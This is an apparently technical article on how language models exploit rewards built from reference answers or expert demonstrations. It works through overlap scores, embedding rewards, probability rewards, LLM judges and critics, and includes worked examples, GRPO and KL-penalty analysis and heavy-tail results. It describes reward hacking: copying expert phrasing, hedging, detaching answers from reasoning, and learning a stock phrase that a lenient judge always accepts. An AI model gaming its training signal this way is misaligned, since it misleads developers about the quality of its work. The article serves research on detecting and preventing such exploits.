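# How language models exploit rewards built from reference answers and expert demonstrations

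## How a reference answer or a demonstration becomes a reward

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after a given text, and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final figure with the known one or by running the code against tests. Most questions that people bring to a doctor, a lawyer or an editor cannot be checked this way, but they often come with an answer that an expert wrote. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups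 built rewards from such answers. The model earns reward for coming close to what the expert wrote or for passing as the expert. Both kinds of reward are proxies, scores that stand in for a quality nobody can compute, and a model can learn to raise its score without writing better answers.

### Training on relative scores

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning the distribution over outputs that it defines for each prompt. The policy usually writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its final answer. The reward is generally a single number for the whole output, given only at the end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the credit-assignment problem to this sparsity, because the algorithm has no direct way to determine which reasoning steps earned the reward.

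The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) most open-source training frameworks now use it by default. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath runs. Output $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, which the algorithm turns into an advantage:

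$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first output has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a tiny difference in the proxy, such as one more matching word, can change the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of an output, so when an output scores above its group's average, training reinforces a padded opening sentence along with the step that solved the problem.

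A similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each reward with a baseline, the average reward of the other outputs in the group. In the example, the first output gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for this simpler method in language-model training, treating the whole output as a single action because only whole outputs get a reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an output's own reward out of the baseline keeps the estimated direction of improvement unbiased.

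Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for diverging from the initial policy (the model before reinforcement learning). A weight called beta sets the penalty's strength. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each output's initial probability by a factor exponential in its reward divided by beta, so a small beta lets the policy change a lot to raise the proxy reward. DeepSeekMath used a beta of 0.04. According to the textbook, many reasoning set-ups now switch the penalty off.

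### Why many fields have no checker

A rule-based checker works for mathematics when the answer is short and can be written in only a few ways. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected exam questions with reference answers, which are answers from the dataset used to score a response. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share fell to 45.4% for questions across many college subjects, with medicine, law and economics among the most frequent. The school mathematics answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with one word in GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic problems.

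In law and medicine, answers are hard to compare with a reference mostly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One lawyer might write that no contract arose for want of consideration, and another that the promise does not bind because the other side gave nothing in return. These are the same answer, but a string comparison would find almost no overlap. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Isabelle, but a proof in ordinary prose is hard to grade because the question already states the conclusion, which leaves no final answer to compare, only the argument to assess.

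Writing is harder still, because there may be no single right answer to reword. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that open-ended outputs can be valid in many forms while each meets only part of the request, so no single deterministic criterion can determine whether an output succeeds. Models optimised without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) links to the complaint about "AI slop".

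These fields do have examples. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) mentions highly upvoted answers on the question site Stack Exchange, and names analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as tasks that lack a verifier. A scorer can compare each output with an expert text, using it as a reference answer, or learn from the same text what expert work looks like, using it as a demonstration.

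### Five rewards

The oldest kind of proxy is an overlap metric, a score for shared words or phrases. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, popularised the single-word version: treat output and reference as bags of words, count the matches $m$, and take the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that match) and recall (the share of reference words that the output covers). With $|y|$ words in the output and $|a^*|$ in the reference this comes to

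$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|y| + |a^*|}$$

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words and penalises outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE emphasises recall. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU directly as the GRPO reward for general instructions in *BLEUBERI*, though they acknowledged that such metrics have a reputation for being gameable.

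Embedding similarity tries to get past the wording. An encoder network turns each text into a vector, such that texts of similar meaning should get vectors that point in similar directions, and the reward grows with the cosine of the angle between them. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers in the Italian medical-school entrance exam with the reward

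$$r = 4\,[\cos(v_{\text{out}}, v_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(v_{\text{out}}, \bar v)]$$

where $\bar v$ is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the data. They subtract the second term because the cosine between any two explanations is high. The subtraction also lowers the score of text that resembles explanations in general more than this one in particular. The encoder compares the explanation that the student would read; for the hidden reasoning trace the policy earned a separate fixed reward as long as the trace was not empty. Pappone and colleagues warn that a policy could still game the reward in ways they did not foresee.

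A probability reward needs no outside scorer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let the policy write a trace and an answer, cut out the answer, put the reference answer in its place, and read off the probability that the policy gives each of its tokens. In the plainest form the reward is the probability of the whole reference answer $a^*$ given the prompt $p$ and the trace $z$:

$$r = \pi(a^* \mid p, z)$$

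Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. But an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast with length. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Yu and colleagues use the mean of the token probabilities instead, partly because a single low-probability synonym can change the product sharply. For token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), the products differ fivefold, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study the logarithm of the probability, which stays usable for long answers and penalises confident errors heavily. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) observes that two earlier probability methods, including RLPR, had been tried only on reference answers of about ten words.

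RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. In group-relative training, the subtraction alone cancels out because it is the same for every output to a prompt. Setting negative results to zero still has an effect, because every trace that makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning gets the same reward of zero.

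In the fourth design a judge, a second language model, compares the output with the reference answer and returns a verdict. Su and colleagues prompt the judge with the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response. The rule is

$$r = 1 \text{ if the judge writes } 1, \qquad r = 0 \text{ if it writes } 0$$

and a softer version replaces these with the judge's own probabilities: the probability of a 1 when the judge writes 1, and one minus the probability of a 0 when it writes 0, so that a confident rejection earns close to nothing. Developers use relatives of this design outside the laboratory too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an openly released model, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response, with a penalty for length built into its score. A further verifier cuts the judge's own training reward when it reaches the right preference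 by flawed logic.

The fifth reward has no fixed scorer. Cai and colleagues train a critic alongside the policy. The critic gets a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, without being told which is which, and it names one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy's reward is

$$r = 1 \text{ if the critic picks the policy's answer}, \quad \tau \text{ for a tie}, \quad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

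with $\tau$ a setting between 0 and 1. The critic earns 1 for finding the expert's answer and its own tie reward for a tie. One model plays both parts. As the policy comes to resemble the expert, the critic has to find subtler differences, so the standard moves during training.

Of these five designs, only the probability reward depends on what the reasoning trace says. It does not use the policy's own final answer, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that there is no need even to sample one. The overlap metric, the encoder, the judge and the critic all use the visible answer or part of it. A developer could also show the trace to a judge or a critic. Hiding the trace is called answer-only scoring.

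### One question and four outputs

Suppose the question is why a certain bridge collapsed, and the six-word reference answer is "metal fatigue in a suspension eyebar". An eyebar is a long steel bar with a hole at each end; some old suspension bridges hang from chains of them. The policy samples four outputs: a wrong answer that copies the expert's phrasing, a correct answer in different words, a list of possible causes, and an opening phrase with nothing after it.

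| Output | Words | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| metal fatigue in a suspension cable | 6 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| an eyebar cracked after years of repeated load | 8 | 1 | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| metal fatigue, corrosion, overload or a failed weld in a suspension cable or eyebar | 14 | 6 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| let us think about this step by step | 8 | 0 | 0/14 = 0 |

The wrong answer has a precision and recall of 5/6, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is also 5/6. The correct answer has a precision of 1/8 and a recall of 1/6. The official SQuAD script ignores articles, which changes the F1 scores to 0.80 and 0.17 but keeps their order. BLEU gives the wrong answer 0.76. It gives the correct answer zero, unless the software smooths the counts, because that answer shares no two-word sequence with the reference. With the four F1 scores as rewards, the GRPO formula gives the wrong answer an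 advantage of 1.30, the list 0.61, the correct answer −0.75 and the empty phrase −1.17, so one training step makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely.

An encoder would probably score the correct paraphrase higher than F1 does, since metal fatigue means cracking under repeated load. But the cable answer differs from the reference by a single noun and may well score higher than the paraphrase. The list could also score high because it mentions everything in the reference, while the empty phrase should score low. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines the cosine with a model that tests whether two texts contradict each other, which might detect that the cable answer contradicts the reference.

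A probability reward depends on how likely the policy finds each of the six reference words after a given trace. The numbers here are invented and assume one token per word. A trace that wrongly settles on a cable might leave the policy giving 0.9 to each of the first five words and 0.02 to "eyebar". A trace that correctly settles on the eyebar, but reasons in terms of cracks and loads, might leave the policy sure of the part but unsure of the phrasing, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The product is higher for the correct trace (0.026 against 0.012), but the mean is higher for the wrong one (0.75 against 0.62). One improbable token lowers the mean much less than the product, which helps when the policy merely prefers a synonym for that word but is a problem when the word is the answer.

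The wording of the list doesn't affect this reward, because the reference answer replaces the list. A trace that keeps four causes open could still leave about a quarter of the probability on the right one, which scores higher than a confident mistake, and by a wide margin if the reward uses log probabilities. If the empty phrase is the whole trace, the probability of the reference answer stays roughly what it was without reasoning, so the reward is about zero after RLPR's subtraction.

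The main reason to use a judge is that a competent one should accept the paraphrase and reject the cable answer. How it scores the list, which contains the right cause and three wrong ones, depends on its instructions. It should return 0 for the empty phrase, but the reward rule does not guarantee that it will.

The critic's output is harder to predict because it depends on how far training has gone. Early on, the critic might label the cable answer and the expert's answer a tie because they are so similar, unless it has learned enough about the bridge to pick the eyebar. If the experts in the data write short noun phrases, the critic may identify the correct paraphrase as the policy's because it is a full clause about years of repeated load. The list and the empty phrase should also be easy to identify, since they don't match the experts' style either.

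### Exploits and other failures

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for the true quality of output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward, and call the difference the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x, y) = r^*(x, y) - \tilde r(x, y)$$

A proxy that differed from the true reward by the same amount for every output would do no harm, since group-relative training subtracts the group's mean. The proxy does harm when it reverses the order of two outputs, as F1 does with the cable and the eyebar. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true ranking.

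A proxy can rank answers quite well on average and still be exploitable. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two model answers, and measured how often BLEU picked the same one. With five reference answers from other models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have agreed 65.1% of the time, and BLEU with one reference from a very small model agreed only 60.9% of the time. But the models that wrote the answers being compared had not been trained to score well on BLEU. Training a policy to raise a proxy score moves it towards outputs unlike those on which the proxy was tested, so the earlier agreement is no longer good evidence that the proxy ranks answers well. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

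An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while quality stays the same or falls. Training can also fail in ways that give the policy no undeserved reward. If every output in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the reference answer is long and its probability is close to zero after every trace, a plain probability reward gives almost no signal. If a critic can only guess, its rewards are mostly noise. These failures need different remedies from exploits, so it is important to tell them apart. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Under an exploit, the reward rises without a matching improvement in the real metrics, whereas in stalled learning the reward stays flat.

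The evidence on rewards from expert answers concerns a few symptoms of exploitation. A policy may copy the expert's phrasing without the content. It may also hedge by wording an answer to match several possible references. The counterpart of hedging under a probability reward is probability spreading, where the policy leaves some weight on each of several answers. Length and format drift more slowly, as outputs grow, shrink or take on headings and set phrases because these changes raise the score. This drift is often harder to identify as exploitation, since some of it may be real improvement.

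Two more symptoms concern the reasoning trace. The policy may skip the trace, writing few or no words before the answer. This is an exploit only if the reward goes up and the answers get no better. The policy may also show detachment, where it still writes a trace, but the answer would be the same without it or even contradicts it. Answer-only scoring cannot detect detachment because it gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by an invented derivation.

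Leniency is the judge's tendency to accept wrong or empty answers. Researchers measure it by the false positive rate, the share of such answers that the judge accepts. A low false positive rate is more of a concern in training than in ordinary grading, because the policy samples many outputs and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If the judge accepts an empty phrase and rejects the other three outputs in a group of four, the phrase gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would get in its place.

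## What mathematical analysis predicts

Some of a policy's behavior under these rewards follows from the formulas alone. These formulas give predictions about long answers, uncertainty, judge errors and the KL penalty, each specific enough that an experiment could disprove it.

### Long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters predicted reference proofs after its own reasoning traces, before any training on them. The average natural log-probability was −1.18 per token, so a typical token of the proof had a probability of about 0.31. For a 200-token proof, the total is −236, or a probability of about $10^{-103}$. This is also the expected rate of reproducing the proof word for word, so the policy would have to write about $10^{103}$ proofs to reproduce it once, and it learns nothing from rewards this small.

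In practice, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. Single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, and most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation that is far larger than differences of this size. Exact arithmetic wouldn't help much. If two traces' average log-probabilities per token differ by only 0.05 over 200 tokens, their total log-probabilities differ by 10 and their probabilities by a factor of 22,000, so one trace in each group would usually receive nearly all the credit. RLPR's mean token probability and the log-probability both avoid the problem.

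The log-probability reward has a different weakness, which is visible in its gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. The objective is the average of the reward over the traces $z$ that the policy writes:

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid p)\,\log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)$$

Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms. The first contains the gradient of the trace's probability. Multiplying and dividing by that probability, a step that *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains, turns it into an average over sampled traces:

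$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid p) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a trace more or less likely according to its reward. The second term, which contains no reward, raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever trace the policy wrote, as supervised fine-tuning on expert answers does.

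On long answers, the second term, which is supervised, can dominate the update. Suppose four traces give the proof log-probabilities of −235, −236, −238 and −239. Subtracting the average leaves weights of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for the reinforcement term, and each weight applies to every token of its trace, whether or not that token helped. These updates are noisy and partly cancel. The supervised term has the same weight for all four traces and trains the same 200 answer tokens in the same direction. If the traces have no bearing on the proof, the reinforcement term averages to zero and only supervised fine-tuning is left. The differences between traces may also shrink as the model gets better at writing the proof after any trace, which would weaken the reinforcement term further. Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered this as one of several explanations for why the traces in their proof runs shrank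 to a few tokens.

For the plain probability reward, the same derivation multiplies both terms by $\pi(a^* \mid p, z)$, so a trace that leaves the answer improbable contributes almost nothing to either. The log reward lacks this factor, so its supervised term keeps its full weight even after a useless trace. The policy therefore learns to give the expert's answer whether or not its reasoning leads to it, which is one way detachment can arise.

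If the supervised term causes useless reasoning traces, removing it should make them rarer. *RLP* (2025), a pretraining method that rewards reasoning before the next token, removes the term by treating the reward as a constant when computing the gradient.

### Doubt

Suppose the policy has reasoned as far as it can about a question with two candidate answers, and in such cases the reference is A 60% of the time and B 40%. The policy gives A a probability of $q$ and B the rest. The expected probability reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which rises linearly with $q$ and is highest at $q = 1$. The expected log reward is $0.6 \ln q + 0.4 \ln(1-q)$. Its slope, $0.6/q - 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.6$, so it is highest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies of the reference answers.

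| Probability on A and B | Expected probability reward | Expected log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.60 | −∞ |
| 90/10 | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 60/40 | 0.52 | −0.67 |

The log reward should make models spread out their probability, and the probability reward should make them overconfident. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that being certain of a wrong answer, instead of 99% sure of it, barely lowers the probability reward but lowers the log reward enormously.

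A 60/40 spread accurately reflects the policy's information, so spreading is not an exploit in itself. But it lowers accuracy when the policy samples its answers at random. A policy at 60/40 then matches the reference 52% of the time, compared with 60% for one that always answers A. With greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, both should score 60%. The log reward should therefore lead to lower accuracy than the probability reward on sampled answers and about the same accuracy on greedy ones.

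The same arithmetic applies to what the policy writes in its trace. A trace that concludes the answer is A might raise $q$ to 0.99. Under the probability reward, it earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.52 for a trace that leaves the question open. Under the log reward, the averages are −1.85 and −0.67. The log reward therefore favours traces that leave the question open unless the reasoning has actually settled it. Both rewards favour better reasoning that makes the right answer easier to identify.

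The log reward also penalises uneven traces, and can favour a less accurate policy. If half of a policy's traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.001, sampled answers are right 45% of the time, but the average log reward is −3.5. A policy whose every trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.1 is right only 10% of the time, but has an average log reward of −2.3. This is because the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and a few very bad traces lower it a lot. JEPO, an earlier method that Kwiatkowski and colleagues include in their comparison, narrows the gap between the two by averaging the probabilities over a group of traces before taking the logarithm.

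In free text, A and B might be two wordings of the same correct answer. The probability reward would then train the policy to settle on the more common wording, and any probability on a third wording would earn no reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this as a trade-off in which the plain probability reward avoids a judge's error of accepting wrong answers but, like an exact-match test, rejects some correct ones.

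### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Whether that is a good trade depends on which kind of error does more harm. Let $\rho^+$ be a judge's false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, Gupta and Joshi show that the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ (a different $J$ from the objective above). With a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7 and the policy learns the right thing more slowly. At $J = 0$ it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to answer wrongly.

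In this model, false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes their effects differ. Take a policy that is right 10% of the time and two judges with a $J$ of 0.3. The first accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the second accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of correct ones. The gap between correct and wrong answers is 0.62 standard deviations under the first judge and 0.89 under the second, because random acceptances add more noise when most answers are wrong. This could explain part of a result on code generation that Gupta and Joshi cite. At a $J$ of 0.3, runs with mostly false acceptances ended at a score of 14.6 and runs with mostly false rejections at 16.0, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the first judge gives the larger gap.

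A bigger asymmetry arises when the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and the output, for example on a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why for a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training maximises the probability of acceptance, which is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one, so the objective does not favour correct answers over accepted wrong ones.

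Suppose the policy answers 30% of questions correctly and the judge accepts 1% of the wrong answers. If those acceptances are random, $J$ is 0.99 and training hardly changes. Suppose instead that the same 1% consists of a single stock phrase that the judge always accepts. The phrase makes up 0.7% of outputs, so more than a third of groups of 64 outputs contain it. It gets the same reward as a correct answer, and it is much easier to learn because it works for every question. The expected update for an output is proportional to its frequency times its advantage, so the phrase's share of outputs grows faster as it becomes more common.

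False rejections don't create this feedback. Training makes the rejected answers rarer, and if the judge accepts another correct answer to the same question, the policy can move to that one. The judge then errs less often as training continues. The analysis therefore predicts that false rejections mostly slow a run down, whereas false acceptances can ruin it.

A false acceptance does no lasting harm if the policy never produces the output that triggers it, or if that output earns little more than a genuine attempt. The errors may also be specific to particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors in unit tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on held-out problems, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

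False rejections can do lasting harm when they cover a whole class of correct answers, because the policy then has no accepted alternative to move to. They may also occur mostly on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 49% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. If the amount of training is fixed, the policy may also never make up for a delay. And if a judge rejects paraphrases but accepts the expert's own phrasing, the policy can avoid rejection by copying that phrasing, so false rejections may encourage copying, which is one of the symptoms of exploitation.

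This asymmetry has been argued for but not yet proved. The mathematical analysis of learning rates covers random errors, and Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a similar analysis for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. A developer who accepts the argument might trust a judge's rejections more than its acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes this for judges whose rejections are nearly always right, and treats accepted answers as unlabelled. The approach is limited by how few wrong answers some judges reject. Public code tests flagged 82–91% of wrong answers, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones.

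### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage when the judge, or any other proxy, is wrong. With $\pi_0$ for the initial policy, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\tilde r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $\tilde r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta - \lambda = 0$. Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every output, the solution is

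$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}$$

Cai and colleagues use the same formula as the starting point for their critic. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, divide the formula for one output by the formula for another, which removes the unknown constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(\tilde r(y_1) - \tilde r(y_2))/\beta}$$

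Suppose an exploit $y_1$ starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 relative to an honest answer $y_2$. The exploit earns a reward of 1 and the honest answer earns 0.

| β | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Odds of the exploit at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.04 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | 7 million |
| 0.001 | $10^{434}$ | $10^{430}$ |

Halving beta from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a rare exploit into the usual output. The odds of the exploit are even at a beta of 0.109, which is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000. DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04 is well below that threshold. At 0.001, the value in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' mathematics runs, the penalty has no practical effect on the outcome training would reach.

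At such a value of beta, the policy is held back because training stops long before the optimum. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled up to 256 outputs per step in those runs. At 256 outputs per step, a policy would produce an exploit with odds of 1 to 10,000 about once in 39 steps. Training can reinforce only the outputs that the policy samples, so a short run may never find the exploit. A longer run with the same beta might, so a clean result after a few hundred steps is weak evidence that the policy would stay clean after a few thousand.

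The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the reward. In the same study's baseline with a rule-based checker, a correct answer earned 100, so a beta of 0.001 was equivalent to 0.00001 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. GRPO complicates this further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small reward differences before the penalty applies.

The formula assumes that the code computes the penalty's gradient correctly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking implementation that averages the difference between the current and initial policies' log-probabilities over the sampled tokens. With the samples held fixed, the initial policy's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and don't affect the update. The penalty therefore need not pull the policy back towards its starting point, however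 large beta is.

Even a correct penalty affects exploits and improvements alike. A correct answer that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and earns a reward advantage of 1 also ends at odds of 2.2 or 0.015 to 1, depending on beta, so a beta large enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses an equally rare good answer. He and colleagues therefore argue for penalising only outputs with doubtful scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty also slows training. They argue that exploits often lie at sharp maxima of the proxy, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot, and that training should favour flatter maxima. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it is only suggestive for text.

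### Heavy tails

For some rewards, even a very strict limit on divergence from the initial policy does not limit the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a reward heavy-tailed if $\bar F(x)$, the probability of a score above $x$ under the initial policy, falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every positive $t$. The paper proves that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the initial policy.

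The proof moves a small probability, $c/t$, onto outputs that score above a threshold $t$. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With $c = 10$ and $t$ = 1 million, the move adds about 0.00015 nats of divergence (measured with natural logarithms) if $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$, a heavy tail, and about 10 nats if $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, a light tail. Under a heavy tail, the added divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows, so a policy can earn a very large proxy reward from rare, extremely overrated outputs while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. When true quality has a light tail, true quality can end up no better than before training.

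The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They add that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

None of the five rewards built from expert answers meets the premise, because each has an upper limit. Overlap scores, probabilities, and the judge's and critic's rewards all run from 0 to 1. The embedding reward of Pappone and colleagues cannot exceed 8, since a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The log-probability has no lower limit but cannot exceed zero. Subtracting the score without reasoning raises that upper limit to another finite value, which is 236 for the 200-token proof above. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the divergence. At a divergence of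 0.00015 nats, the gain is less than 0.01, compared with the gain of 10 that the heavy-tailed reward allowed. A developer could still meet the premise by using an unbounded raw score from a judge or critic in place of its verdict.

The log reward has no lower bound, which causes a different problem. If one trace in a group of four scores −1,000 and the others score about −236, subtracting the mean gives each of the other three a weight of around 190. Training then reinforces all three strongly and almost equally, even if one was better than the others.

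A ceiling on the reward doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. The exploit in the table above needed only a reward of 1, and switching to it entirely requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, or about 0.03 per token over a 300-token output. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as beta goes to zero if quality has no upper limit, both quality and error have light tails, and the error is independent of quality. They doubt that independence holds in practice and give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for increasingly high proxy scores returns mediocre outputs.

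## Training runs rewarded for textual similarity, checked by human or independent ratings

Researchers have trained text generators on similarity scores since at least 2015, longer than on the other rewards built from reference answers. Several early studies also asked people to rate the results, and the gains in score often differed from the gains people noticed, partly because of what the scores count.

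### What the scores count

BLEU starts from four precisions. For $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where each sequence counts at most as often as the reference contains it. With $c$ words in the output and $r$ in the reference,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min(1,\, e^{1-r/c})\;(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor in front is the brevity penalty. Without it, a four-word fragment copied from the reference would get a perfect score. An output at 80% of the reference's length loses 22% of its score. An output longer than the reference has no such penalty, although its extra words usually lower the precisions.

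ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is usually an F1 score that uses the length of that subsequence as the number of matches.

Take "the drug did not lower blood pressure in 40 patients" as the reference answer.

| Output | Fault | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug did lower blood pressure in 40 patients | negation missing | 0.67 | 0.95 |
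| the drug did not lower blood pressure in 400 patients | number changed | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| the drug did or did not lower or raise blood pressure in 4, 40 or 400 patients | hedged | 0 | 0.74 |
| blood pressure did not lower the drug in 40 patients | words reordered | 0 | 0.60 |
| forty people took it without any fall in blood pressure | none | 0 | 0.20 |

False statements get the two highest scores, as with the eyebar and the cable, and the only correct answer comes last. The BLEU scores of zero again come from unsmoothed counts, here of four-word sequences. The hedged answer contains the whole reference in the right order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 1 and it loses points only on precision. If the reward were recall alone, the policy could keep adding alternatives without lowering its reward.

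BERTScore replaces exact matches with similar ones. An encoder gives every token a vector that depends on its context. Each output token $y_i$ is then paired with the closest reference token $a_j$, and precision is the average similarity:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(y_i, a_j)$$

Recall does the same for the reference's tokens, and the final score is again the harmonic mean. This helps with synonyms but does little to catch small errors that matter. Suppose nine of the ten tokens match at 0.98 and "400" matches "40" at 0.85. The average is 0.97, and a paraphrase would be unlikely to score that high. Hedging may even lower the score less than it does under ROUGE-L, because "4" and "400" are both close to "40" and so hardly reduce precision.

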